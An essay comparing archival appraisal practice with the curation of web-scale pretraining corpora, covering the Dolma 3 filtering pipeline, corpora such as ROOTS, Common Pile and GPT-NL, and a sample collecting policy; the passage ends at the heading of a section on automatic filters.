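# Applying archival appraisal principles to the curation of web-scale pretraining corpora

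## What archivists do, and how a pretraining corpus is made

Archival appraisal is deciding which records are worth keeping permanently in an archive. A pretraining corpus is the large collection of text or images from which an AI model learns in its first and longest stage of training, before developers fine-tune it for particular uses. Most of the text comes from the web. The people who assemble a corpus face the same kinds of choices as archivists: what to take in, what to record about its origin, who may see it, and how to remove material that should never have gone in. But while an archivist can open a box and read the records, a corpus builder starts with hundreds of billions of web pages and has to leave nearly all of the judging to software.

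### One collection, from offer to possible removal

People make records for an immediate purpose, such as closing a sale or passing on a message. *Selecting and Appraising Archives and Manuscripts* (Yun and Weber, 2026) defines archives as records kept for their enduring value after that purpose has lapsed. Such records can prove that an agreement existed or let a historian check a claim. The word "archives" also refers to the building that houses these records and the organisation that looks after them. That organisation may collect the records of its own parent body or seek out the papers of other people and organisations.

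Princeton University does both. It holds the records of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation founded in 1920, which sends more every year. *Pre-Custodial Considerations* recommends that archivists document a collection in place, before anyone packs or moves it. Yun and Weber also prefer this early stage because the people who made the records are still there to answer questions.

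Appraisal comes next, and archivists return to it several times. The Society of American Archivists, which publishes the profession's standard dictionary, lists the usual grounds as the records' origin and content, authenticity and reliability, order and completeness, condition, and preservation cost. An archivist may apply these to a whole collection, to everything from one creator, or to a single file or item. Hilary Jenkinson, an influential English archivist, held that destroying records was no part of the job. Almost all archivists who appraise for a living have rejected that view. Yun and Weber give the practical reason that people now create far more than any repository can store or describe. They also concede that value is subjective, and that archivists bring their own class, politics and view of history to judging it.

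Staff discarded a good deal of material when they appraised the ACLU records, including clippings from the *New York Times* and other major newspapers, government publications, and mass-circulation memoranda from what Princeton University calls well-known and well-documented organisations. Presumably other libraries hold all of these. In the appraisal note of the finding aid for one part of the collection, Hanson (2011) also lists fundraising, personnel and confidential legal records, and papers with mould damage.

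Once the archive takes legal and physical custody of material, the material becomes an accession. A batch counts as one accession, such as three boxes that a Mrs. Smith donates in one visit, an example the Society of American Archivists quotes. Staff then fill in an accession record, which *Accession Record Elements* treats as the official record of material entering a collection. It documents the transfer and gives later cataloguers a starting point.

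Archivists arrange records by creator rather than by subject. They keep together the fonds, which BC Archives, the provincial archive of British Columbia, defines as the entire body of records by one creator, and they preserve the order in which the creator kept it. For example, one series of Princeton University's own records, letters about gifts to the university, remains alphabetical because the Office of the President filed it that way. Archivists do this to preserve provenance, meaning the origin of material and the history of who made, held and owned it. A historian can learn more from a letter when it is still beside the letters that its recipient filed with it.

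Description makes a collection usable by people who don't already know it. Its main product is the finding aid, a guide to what a collection holds, where it came from and how it is arranged. Yun and Weber want finding aids to cover absences too, so that researchers can learn what never came to the archive and why. In practice, finding aids fall short of this. For Princeton University's *ACLU Memos, 1984-1987*, a single box, the arrangement entry is a stock statement that staff either took no action or did not record it.

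The same box shows how archives handle access. Staff separated the personnel, confidential legal and mould-damaged records and opened the rest. Princeton keeps its own administrative files but restricts access to them for a set time: 30 years from creation for university records in general, 50 for personnel information, and 75 for student information that federal privacy law protects.

Archives may also reappraise material already in their custody. An archivist quoted by the Society of American Archivists justifies this on the grounds that the first decision was wrong or incomplete, or that a better source for the same events has turned up. If the archive then permanently removes the material through a documented procedure, archivists call the removal deaccessioning. According to the Society's *Guidelines for Reappraisal and Deaccessioning* (2012), the profession has increasingly accepted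 both practices since the 1980s but still underuses them.

### A corpus, from crawl to release

Many text corpora draw their raw material from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that gives away copies of more than 300 billion web pages. Its crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, passes over the web roughly once a month. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that one pass took two weeks and captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. Its home page advertises three to five billion new pages a month, but the monthly totals it announced between September 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 1.97 to 2.61 billion, including revisited pages.

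Common Crawl also shapes the material before any corpus builder sees it, much as a dealer or records manager shapes a collection before it reaches an archivist. For example, its crawler cuts off files that exceed a size limit, which was one mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and is now five.

The next steps are easiest to follow in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 language models, because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a document count for almost every step. The corpus began as 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024, so the older, stricter length limit applied to every page.

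| Stage | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Starting collection | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Text extraction removes a web page's display code and keeps the words. Ettinger and colleagues used a fast extractor named Resiliparse. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another web corpus, found that Resiliparse does not reliably recover metadata an archivist would want, such as the publication date, and used a second, slower tool to get it. In the *CORTEX* comparison, four well-known earlier corpora (C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) extract no metadata.

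Rule-based filters then remove documents by simple tests. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages whose addresses appear on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages with heavy internal repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier then guessed the language of each page, and only pages with English text stayed. A last set of rules applied to single sentences. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the collection.

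Deduplication removed three quarters of what was left. Exact copies are easy to find because a program can compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each document's text and keep one document per fingerprint. This removed two thirds of the remaining pages, mostly because crawlers had visited the same sites repeatedly.

A method called MinHash finds near-copies. The program breaks each document into a set of short overlapping fragments. The similarity of two documents A and B is their Jaccard index, |A∩B| / |A∪B|, the number of fragments they share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing the full sets for every pair among billions of documents would take too much computation, so the program applies a random hash function to every fragment and records the smallest value in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard index, so comparing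 the values from a few dozen such functions gives a good estimate of similarity. Ettinger and colleagues grouped likely matches in this way, checked the true similarity inside each group, and kept the version with the latest crawl date. Finally, they looked for passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents, such as a standard page footer, and cut the repeats while keeping at least one copy. This last step removed 14% of the text but very few whole documents.

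A quality classifier is a model that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of good text. For Dolma 3, the good examples were chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and the bad examples were ordinary web pages. A high score therefore means, roughly, that a page reads like a helpful answer. The team also sorted every page into one of 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality tiers, which gave 480 bins.

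Removal of personal details is less uniform. Ettinger and colleagues describe it for the 238 million academic PDFs they crawled themselves, but not for the web pages. They tested whether each PDF was a type of document meant for the public, so a conference paper with names and employers passes but a bank statement with the same facts does not. One language model checked the first page of each PDF for sensitive details, a smaller one classified the document type, and a set of rules combined the results. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached that stage. The web-text pipeline for *K2-V2* (2025), a language model with a similarly open release, covers 99 Common Crawl snapshots and does include a removal step.

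Mixing determines how much of each source and topic the model will see. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. They scored the models in bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the right answer divided by its length in bytes, so lower is better. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts the score of any blend, then searched for the best blend that would total about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without repeating any source more than about four to seven times. The chosen blend gave far more weight to science and software. On models with a billion parameters it improved the score by 0.056 on average, though scores on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. When the team switched to tests that stressed mathematics, coding or question answering,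 the best blend shifted towards that skill.

Within each topic, the team then repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% by quality score and used the top 5% seven times. The finished mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl. About one in eighty pages from the starting collection contributed to it, although many of the missing pages were duplicates.

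The last step is release, which most developers of large models skip. The Allen Institute published the final mix, the larger pool of cleaned text it drew the mix from, a small sample for experiments that need little compute, and the processing code.

### Corpora as informal archives

Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) argue in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* that pretraining corpora are informal archives. In their view, these corpora are mixed bodies of cultural material that mediate people's access to knowledge, which gives power to whoever selects, documents and controls them. In 2020, Jo and Gebru had urged machine-learning researchers to learn from archives how to collect data. Desai and colleagues, who work in information studies, go further and treat the corpus itself as a kind of archive.

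They compare archives and pretraining corpora on five attributes. Both hold cultural material, though a corpus holds only text. An archive records provenance and offers finding aids, while the contents and origins of a corpus may be unknown because it is so large and its makers lacked interest in them. Both contain contested material, which in archives includes private papers, human remains and colonial collections, and in corpora includes private information, copyrighted work and demeaning text. Archives gain authority from their official status and the historians who use them, while corpora gain it from publications, their makers' reputation and the models that developers train on them. Archives shape cultural memory, and corpora shape how people build later corpora.

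The paper also records how four prominent corpora handled the main appraisal questions up to early 2024.

| | WebText | The Pile | ROOTS | Dolma (v1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | OpenAI | EleutherAI, a volunteer group that later became a nonprofit | BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 researchers | Allen Institute for AI |
| Languages and size | English, 0.04 TB | English, 0.8 TB | 59 languages, 1.6 TB | English, 5.4 TB |
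| Quality | Pages with at least 3 "karma" points on Reddit | Off-the-shelf filter, for Common Crawl text only | Rules against repetition, page code and search-engine spam | Rules, some from earlier corpora |
| Toxic language | Blocklist | Mostly documentation, little filtering | Removal of pages with many flagged terms | Separate filters for each source |
| Personal details | No public information | No specific measures; makers stressed that the data were public | Removal of emails, social media handles and IP addresses | Removal of emails, phone numbers and IP addresses; removal requests welcome |
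| Documentation | List of top domains | Some detail on each part | Detailed paper and a search tool | Detailed paper, code and an exploration tool |
| Later history | Never released; outsiders rebuilt it | Offline after a copyright complaint, still in wide use | Partly open, the rest on request | Open to download, with some authentication |

Each row is an appraisal decision, even if its makers didn't call it one, and the argument for applying archival principles is strongest here. Selecting text because it received three upvotes on a discussion site, or because it resembles chatbot answers, implies a theory of value. Desai and colleagues note that builders seldom explain such choices, and that such quality filters have tended to reject text by people from poorer, rural and less educated areas.

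Their claim about authority has also held up well, because developers do build on earlier corpora. Dolma 3, for example, adopted almost all of the DCLM project's judgements about value. Its developers reused text that DCLM had already extracted, followed DCLM's filters closely, took their examples of bad text from one DCLM dataset and worked out their topic proportions on another.

The claim about preservation is weaker. Desai and colleagues suggest that a corpus could end up with the only surviving copy of a page that its owner later edits or deletes. That is possible, but Common Crawl would normally hold the page too. Deduplication makes it less likely still, because if a site owner changes one sentence in a long article, the near-duplicate step in Dolma 3 will tend to keep the later version and discard the earlier one, which is the one a historian would want. Desai and colleagues acknowledge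 that corpora are not archives in the traditional sense, that text without images and layout is no substitute for a proper web archive, and that archives offer no close parallel to the leaking of test questions into training data, one of the field's main worries. Their paper is conceptual, with four examples, and does not measure whether archival methods would produce a better corpus.

### What the difference in purpose changes

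Archivists keep rare and lasting material so that people can read it as evidence, while corpus builders keep text that improves a model, which rarely shows where any of that text came from. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) illustrates the difference because it describes a corpus built from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. Its makers extracted 1.65 billion documents from 71 of the archive's collections and finished with 24.6 million, about 1.5%. The rest was poor or repetitive training material, though still sound as a record of the Portuguese web.

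Rarity is the archival value that corpus builders neglect most. Princeton threw out *New York Times* clippings because the newspaper is easy to find elsewhere. Corpus builders instead count wide circulation slightly in a text's favor. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that heavily duplicated pages tend to be better, and they deliberately repeat the text they rate highest. They also consider a source for pretraining only if it can supply enough tokens to affect the model, and hold back small but valuable sources for a later stage. A unique set of letters, which an archive would want to save, would be too small to qualify for pretraining.

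The fonds and its original order also matter much less in pretraining. Dolma 3 groups pages by topic and quality, regardless of who made them, and cuts repeated passages out of documents. An archivist would call that destroying the record, but it does little harm to training because nobody will read the pages in sequence to find out how an office worked. Authenticity matters less for the same reason. One fake page among three billion will usually make no difference to a model, though many might, whereas a single forged letter can ruin a historian's argument.

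Archivists do not read every sheet in a warehouse of paper. They judge the creator or the series, and the nearest equivalent on the web is the site. Scale is therefore a weaker objection to appraising web pages than it seems, even though no one can appraise 252 billion of them one at a time.

Other archival practices still apply to corpora because they never depended on a reader in a reading room. One is stating the purpose of a selection. The mixing experiments show that a corpus changes with the tests its makers choose, so nobody can judge the selection without knowing what it was for. Recording what was left out, and why, matters more for a corpus than for an archive, because a gap in a model's knowledge is much harder to notice than a gap on a shelf. Provenance still matters, but to different people. The model has no use for it, but authors need it to get a page removed, and auditors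 need it to trace where something harmful came from.

Judging privacy by the kind of document also carries over. Princeton closes personnel files and opens memos, and the rule Ettinger and colleagues wrote for PDFs separates bank statements from conference papers for much the same reason. Reappraisal is partly possible too, at least where developers publish the pool as well as the mix. The web portion of the Dolma 3 pool holds 8.14 trillion tokens, against 4.51 trillion in the mix, so someone who disagrees with the Allen Institute's choices can choose again from the larger collection. To recover the 243 billion documents removed before the pool existed, they would have to start over from Common Crawl.

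## Writing a collecting policy and choosing sources

At one minute a page, a person would need 50 million hours to read three billion web pages, roughly the number in the final Dolma 3 mix. That is 25,000 years of full-time work at about 2,000 hours a year. Reading the 252.6 billion pages that the Allen Institute started from would take more than two million working years.

Judging whole sites takes much less time, but there are still too many to judge them all. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl reached 33.1 million registered domains, and at ten minutes each, judging them would take about 2,800 working years. One person could, however, judge the 1,000 largest domains in three months, at half an hour each. So a corpus team can have people judge its main sources one at a time, but it needs a written rule for everything else. Archivists call such a rule a collecting policy. It states what an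 institution collects, what it does not, and why.

Research data archivists have reached the same view. According to *Selection and appraisal of data*, a guide from the Archaeology Data Service, a British digital archive, high volumes rule out appraising each record and may rule out appraising even each dataset. Staff should appraise at the highest level of grouping that still gives results they can justify. Similarly, Dorey, Hurley and Knazook (2022), in *Appraisal Guidance for the Preservation of Research Data*, have curators accept or refuse a dataset as a whole, and only then pick out individual files to drop or replace.

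### How archivists judge whole bodies of records

Jenkinson argued against selection in a 1922 manual. He thought records make good evidence because the people who produced them were doing their jobs and had no historian in mind. An archivist who selects among them adds a historian's preferences to the evidence, so Jenkinson left any destruction to the office that created the records. But offices have their own reasons for destroying records, as when Gestapo officers burned their files at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution, an example Jo and Gebru (2020) give in *Lessons from Archives*. A corpus builder following Jenkinson would take all of Common Crawl, but that isn't neutral either, because Common Crawl has already chosen which pages to visit and where to cut off long files.

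Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives thought selection was unavoidable, and in 1956 he tried to set rules for it. Records have a primary value for the office that made them, which is usually temporary. Archives are concerned with their secondary value to everyone else, which Schellenberg divided into two kinds. Evidential value is what people can learn from records about how an organisation worked and made decisions. Informational value is what they can learn about people, places and events. Completed census forms have mostly informational value, while the memos in which officials argued over the census questions have mostly evidential value. To judge informational value, Schellenberg asked whether the facts exist elsewhere, how compactly the records present them, and how important they are.

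Informational value is nearly all that matters for a corpus. Of the questions archivists ask about it, whether the facts exist elsewhere applies best to a corpus, since it leads curators to choose a local newspaper over yet another rewrite of a press release.

Schellenberg's method depends on guessing what future researchers will want. Hans Booms, a West German archivist, argued in 1972 that archivists had no authority to impose their own guesses and should rely on what people valued when the records were made. Archivists would study public opinion from the period, draw up a plan of the events and concerns worth documenting, and use it to select records. Booms later moved towards finding a society's values in the functions of the institutions it set up. OpenAI's use of Reddit upvotes to choose pages for WebText is a crude form of Booms's earlier idea, with Reddit's users standing in for society.

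Terry Cook developed macroappraisal at the National Archives of Canada around 1990, when the government was producing far more records than its archivists could review. The archivists first asked what each department was for, which of its programmes mattered most, and where citizens dealt with it or fought it. They looked at the records afterwards, mainly to check that the important programmes had left the expected documents. A branch that decides asylum claims would rank high and one that manages the car fleet would rank low before anyone had read a file from either.

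Cook's method suits the web best, because finding out who runs a site and why often takes minutes. But a large hosting platform serves thousands of purposes, so a curator has to judge its sections or individual accounts separately. Someone also has to read a sample, because a site with a worthy purpose may still contain unusable text.

### Jo and Gebru's lessons from archives

Eun Seo Jo, then at Stanford University, and Timnit Gebru, then at Google, did not want machine-learning researchers to start with whatever data was easiest to obtain. Judging by titles alone, they counted at least seven papers on Twitter, five more on social media and nine on online news at one 2019 computational linguistics conference. They describe two distortions that enter such data before anyone samples or reweights it. Historical bias is real inequality that even an accurate record reproduces, such as the lack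 of women among presidents. Representational bias is the gap between the world and the part of it that exists in digital form. For example, photographs underrepresent women's faces from the United Arab Emirates because of a social stigma.

Jo and Gebru place collecting practices on a scale of human intervention. At the laissez-faire end, researchers crawl in bulk, for example by taking photographs from Flickr to train face recognition. The interventionist end includes curated archives such as Stanford's Hoover archives, which collect material on the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century. Community archives, run by the people whose lives they document, fall in between. Jo and Gebru argue that no point on the scale suits every project, but that a dataset with too little intervention will copy the biases of its source.

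Archivists at Hoover described their appraisal process in a 2019 interview. It has four levels, each with a rough counterpart in building a corpus.

| Level at the Hoover archives | Who decides | Nearest step for a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement: the topics the archive exists to document | Committee | Statement of what the text is for |
| Collection development policy: what to collect, what not, and where and how to look | Committee | List of accepted and refused kinds of source |
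| Appraisal: whether a body of material fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its origin is authentic, what value it will have for future generations | Curators | Decision on one site or dataset |
| Processing, or micro-appraisal: indexing folders or documents, and discarding some as private or irrelevant | Processing staff | Automatic filters on single documents |

Jo and Gebru wrote that such layers of review were unheard of in machine learning. The middle levels are still the least developed. For the web text in Dolma 3, the Allen Institute had a clear objective and elaborate filters, but little in between except a blocklist of sites.

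Jo and Gebru make four main proposals. A dataset should have a public mission statement, which forces its makers to look for what is missing and lets outsiders contribute. Projects should employ full-time curators to weigh the risks and benefits of each kind of material. Those curators should answer to a professional body with an enforceable code of ethics, so that they can resist an employer who wants to lower standards. Institutions should also form data consortia, as libraries have done for a century, to share costs and avoid collecting the same things twice. By 2003 an international coalition listed more than 170 library consortia. Jo and Gebru concede that these consortia drew criticism for bureaucracy and delay, and that richer members could dominate them. Technology companies have a further reason not to join, since their data is part of what they sell.

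Their case study is WebText, the 40 GB of text from eight million documents on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. OpenAI applied the upvote rule and a blocklist, and removed Wikipedia to limit overlap with its tests. Jo and Gebru infer some motives that OpenAI did not state: the text was free and quick to collect, it probably resembled the web text in the tests, and Reddit was familiar enough that no reviewer would ask for a justification. They cite a 2013 survey in which American Reddit users were more likely to be male, young and urban. They also note that upvotes are a doubtful sign of quality, given bots and spurious votes.

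Jo and Gebru then draft two mission statements. One describes WebText as it is, a web-scraped collection for non-commercial research on language models. The other is for a companion dataset of colloquial American English from people who seldom write online. Its collectors would look for older people, women, rural residents, immigrant neighbourhoods and places with poor internet access. They would search community archives, send out recording kits and conduct oral history interviews. Full-time staff would run the project, and committees with outside experts would rule on extremist or otherwise sensitive text.

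The WebText statement would not have changed anything, because it describes a decision already made and gives nobody grounds to refuse a source. The companion statement does rule things out, and it is also practical at GPT-2's scale. Forty gigabytes is perhaps seven billion words, and an hour of speech yields about 9,000, so under 8,000 hours of interviews would make up 1% of WebText. The same share of Dolma 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would take around five million hours. Interviews can no longer make up a noticeable share of a large corpus, so a team that wants those voices has to find existing collections of text.

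### A sample policy and five sources

The Archaeology Data Service lists seven criteria for choosing sources: relevance to the institution's purpose, scientific or historical value, uniqueness, freedom to redistribute, the difficulty of recreating the data, cost, and documentation. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), which describes the open part of the training text for a publicly funded Dutch language model, gives a shorter list: data must be useful to the model, carry a licence that allows commercial use, and not contain a large amount of harmful or biased material. A collecting policy for a pretraining corpus could combine the two lists.

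1. The project supplies text for training general language models in English, Dutch and Frisian, and anyone may download the result.
2. The project collects text that its writers published for a general audience and that the project has a legal right to redistribute.
3. The project does not collect writing that people shared within a limited group, or pages whose main purpose is to attract search traffic.
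4. Curators decide on whole sites, or on sections of a site that serve different purposes, after reading a sample of 50 pages.
5. A source must offer at least ten million words. Frisian sources have no minimum.
6. A curator may refuse any source. Only the review committee may reverse a refusal, and the training team has no vote on it.
7. Curators record every decision with its date and reason, refusals included, and look at each accepted source again after two years.
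8. Sites that no curator has reviewed stay out.

A government site is the easiest of the five sources to accept, but only in part. Laws, reports and council minutes go in if their licence allows it. Letters that citizens sent to a public consultation stay out until someone has checked what the writers were told about publication. The volume of government text is also a concern. In the GPT-NL corpus, municipal council documents supply 14.1 billion of the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, and a model that learned Dutch mostly from such documents might well write in an administrative style. Van Oort and colleagues also warn that three of their government collections may share documents, because nobody removed duplicates across collections.

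The policy excludes a patient forum, and this exclusion loses more of value than any other. Members describe side effects and daily routines in words that leaflets don't use, so Schellenberg would have rated the informational value highly. But they wrote for one another, and making their posts publicly accessible online doesn't make them publications for a general audience. Whether members would consent to some narrower use is a question of access, which an archive would settle separately.

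Shadow libraries, sites that give away copyrighted books without permission, hold excellent text. A curator can still reject them without taking a sample, because the project has no right to redistribute the books. Books3, a collection of this kind, drew the copyright complaint that took The Pile offline. According to *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), sudden removals like this one make earlier research impossible to repeat and waste small developers' investment. It is better to note which books would have been useful and ask their publishers for permission.

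A content farm publishes cheap articles in bulk to draw visitors from search engines. Automatic filters may well accept its pages because they are grammatical, stay on topic and often read like helpful answers. A curator who asks Cook's question about what the site is for can reject it in a few minutes. The record of the rejection needs a date, since a respectable local site can become a content farm after its domain lapses and someone else buys it.

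The fifth source, a Frisian weekly newspaper, is the most worth pursuing. Van Oort and colleagues describe C5, a collection of Creative Commons-licensed web pages from seven Common Crawl snapshots, which has 92.6 million documents in English and 230,910 in Frisian. A size threshold designed for English would exclude the newspaper, so the policy waives the threshold. Permission is harder to get. GPT-NL gained about 25 billion extra Dutch tokens through agreements with Dutch news publishers and other partners, but the project can release only metadata about that text. A corpus that anyone may download needs more generous terms, which a small publisher may reasonably refuse. Issues old enough to be out of copyright would be a fair second best.

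### Corpora whose makers chose the sources

The BigScience workshop tried choosing sources on a large scale in 2021 and 2022. As Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) describe in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, 62% of the corpus's 1.6 terabytes came from sources that participants had selected and documented. At hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, participants entered 252 sources into a shared catalogue, at least 21 for each category of language. They also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical spread of the English, Spanish and Chinese text.

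Many of the chosen sources did not end up in the corpus. The websites and the home pages from the catalogue made up 614 domains. Common Crawl's archives held nothing for 48 of them and no ordinary web pages for 27 more. Others duplicated better copies, were too repetitive, or shrank below two megabytes after cleaning, which left 147 datasets. Staff also dropped datasets in which they found too much search-engine spam, and very small ones, but only in languages that already had plenty of text. Because of a software bug, the GitHub portion contained only code under the GPL, a licence that GPT-NL's makers later left off their list.

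The other 38% was filtered web text. Laurençon and colleagues write that it was added because BigScience wanted to compare its BLOOM model with others that relied on Common Crawl, and because research at the time stressed quantity. Letting the community choose sources also skewed the corpus, because the languages included depended on who took part. African languages ended up with 0.4 gigabytes, against 1,322 for the languages of Eurasia, partly because the community could not collect text that nobody had put online.

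BLOOM alone cannot show how much careful source selection helped, because that requires comparing identical models trained on different corpora. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Common Pile v0.1*. Their corpus contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. They excluded several popular datasets because of what they call licence laundering, in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to give. For web text, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 470,000 hours of speech.

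The team first trained small models of 1.7 billion parameters, one per corpus, on 28 billion tokens each. The model trained on Common Pile text scored higher on every test than those trained on three other openly licensed corpora. Compared with the model trained on FineWeb, a strong corpus of ordinary web text, it scored higher on science and academic knowledge but lower on most tests, and markedly lower on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suspect this is because the Common Pile has too few personal blogs, hobby pages and sports pages, which people seldom publish under open licences. If so, the collecting policy lowered the model's common-sense scores.

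They then trained two models with seven billion parameters. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat comparable models, including the first Llama, on more than half the tests and did especially well on code. The one trained on two trillion roughly matched Llama 2, but there was so little text left that some sources had to be repeated up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests. The experiment shows that openly licensed text can produce a decent model, but not how good such a model can get. The models in the comparison were also a year or two old at the time.

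Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs, has more tokens than the Common Pile, at almost exactly two trillion, and covers many more languages. It draws on government papers, digitised books and newspapers, scientific articles and code. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped, because so much open material is in PDFs and library databases that crawlers miss. Two small models trained on Common Corpus performed about as well as others of their size. In the 1.7-billion-parameter comparison, the model trained on it did worse than the one trained on the Common Pile, but the tests were in English and Common Corpus contains much less English.

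The two teams apply nearly the same licence rule but disagree about sources. Langlais and colleagues built the science collection in Common Corpus largely on OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex because its licence information is unreliable. Over similar doubts, they also rejected YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts that Common Corpus includes.

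The GPT-NL corpus shows how such a decision can affect other teams' corpora. Van Oort and colleagues' stated rules are stricter than either team's. They exclude Wikipedia because its licence requires anything derived from it to carry the same licence, and they assume that a trained model may count as derived. For web pages they wanted no wrongly labelled text, and kept 37 million words of the 2.8 billion Dutch tokens in C5. Yet they took YouTube Commons and OpenAlex from Common Corpus. Machine translations of the YouTube transcripts make up 17% of their Dutch text, and OpenAlex papers make up 23% of their English text. A team that reuses a collection usually relies on the evidence behind its licence labels, so a strict licence rule is only as reliable as that evidence.

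The most recent example, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), is much smaller. It presents 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, with a rights review for each source and a basis in law or library records for every document. Its makers also published lists of everything they crawled but left out, which is more than most archives offer.

| Corpus | Size | Rule for choosing sources | Models trained on it |
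|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS | 1.6 TB in 59 languages, 13 of them programming languages | Participants' catalogue, plus filtered web text | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters |
| Common Pile | 8 TB, mainly English | Public domain and open licences, share-alike included | Two of 7 billion parameters, competitive with Llama 1 and 2 |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens, multilingual | Public domain and open licences, share-alike included | Two small models, comparable to others of their size |
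| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 36 billion Dutch tokens, 207 billion English, 48 billion German and Danish, 232 billion of code | Public domain and permissive licences only | GPT-NL, together with text under private agreements |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 3.1 billion words of Polish | Pre-1918 texts with reviewed rights | A series trained from scratch |

### Who decides and who pays

GPT-NL's data evaluation team has the clearest authority to refuse a source. It samples each dataset, reads examples near the filters' cut-off points and adjusts the thresholds, partly because a filter for Dutch can mistake dialect for bad Dutch. It then does a risk analysis and can reject the whole dataset for harmful language, personal information or poor quality. Datasets that pass with a high risk rating are generally repeated less in training. The team can also overrule its own criteria. It made what an archivist would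 recognise as an ordinary appraisal decision when it kept the archival collections despite a lot of harmful content, openly explaining that they hold so much of the history of Dutch culture.

Most dataset makers have had no such structure. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, interviewed 18 of them in 2022, including people behind Common Crawl and C4. One said there were no real guidelines for common problems such as privacy and copyright, and another described dataset making as "just something people do". A team that filmed people assembling furniture could not afford to recruit more women, who made up only a quarter of the participants, and a standard program for tracking body position worked worse on women. Orr and Crawford want dataset work to become a profession with its own norms. Only two of the 18 worked for companies, so the interviews are weak evidence about how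 commercial laboratories choose data.

A profession would not by itself provide the enforcement that Jo and Gebru hope for. They note that an archivist who breaks a code of conduct can lose membership of a professional body. But the Society of American Archivists' *SAA Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics* presents its core values as a reminder of how archivists should strive to act. Losing membership would also deter curators only if their employers required membership, and AI companies don't. The employer or funder probably has to give curators written authority to refuse a source before they need it.

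The Council of the Society of American Archivists approved an AI task force in March 2026, after Clemens, Diaz and colleagues (2026) submitted a proposal, *Establish Committee on AI (COAI)*, in February. The *AI Task Force* charter provides for 15 members, including a Council liaison and one staff member. They must produce a statement of values within six months, a list of AI skills for the profession within 12, and guidance on practice within 22. Part of the rationale for the task force is that AI developers often use archives' records and digitised collections as training sets, as Clemens, Diaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Establish the AI Task Force (AITF)*.

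The task force is unlikely to change how anyone selects a corpus. Its assignments concern archivists who use AI or deal with donors, and the Society budgets 20 hours of staff time a year for it. The values statement could still matter indirectly, because it is meant to cover partnerships, and corpus builders may have to ask archives for large digitised collections.

Public or charitable money paid for much of the work on openly licensed text. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs funds GPT-NL, and the Mozilla Foundation and the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures supported the Common Pile. Commercial developers say that review of this kind is too slow and expensive. Jo and Gebru largely agree, writing that full-time staff, documentation and active collecting take money and time, and that many machine-learning projects exist to make a profit. They also admit that selective collecting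 concentrates power in the people who select, though a committee still spreads it more widely than a single engineer would.

The objection about staff time is the weakest part of the reply. Kandpal and colleagues, most of them at universities and nonprofits, checked 1,000 domains and 2,000 video channels by hand, and a company that can afford a frontier training run can afford to do the same. Keeping everything also costs money. The Archaeology Data Service answers the claim that storage is cheap by pointing to backups, upkeep and the difficulty of finding anything. A corpus builder has a stronger answer, because every page kept uses computing time in training.

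The main drawback of a strict policy is the amount of text it excludes. Langlais and colleagues put the training data of leading models in 2025 at 14 to 36 trillion tokens, many times what openly licensed sources have supplied so far. A commercial developer who followed the last clause of the sample policy and excluded every site that no curator had reviewed would run out of text. The developer could instead review the largest sites by hand, reject the shadow libraries and content farms among them, and admit unreviewed sites by default. This would take one person a few months and leave tens of millions of smaller sites to be screened only by automatic filters.

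## Filtering documents automatically

Software filters decide page by page what enters a corpus from the tens of millions of sites that no curator reviews. A filter is an automatic rule or classifier that keeps or drops documents or parts of them. Archivists distinguish appraisal from selection, which means applying an appraisal decision to particular records. Bayeck, Colavizza and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Recommendations on Using Artificial Intelligence in Archival Appraisal and Selection*, written after an international webinar, that AI may have more to offer in selection than in appraisal. Corpus filters fit that division because they apply appraisal decisions that people made when they chose the filter's word list, its examples of good text or its cut-off score.

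### What each kind of filter values

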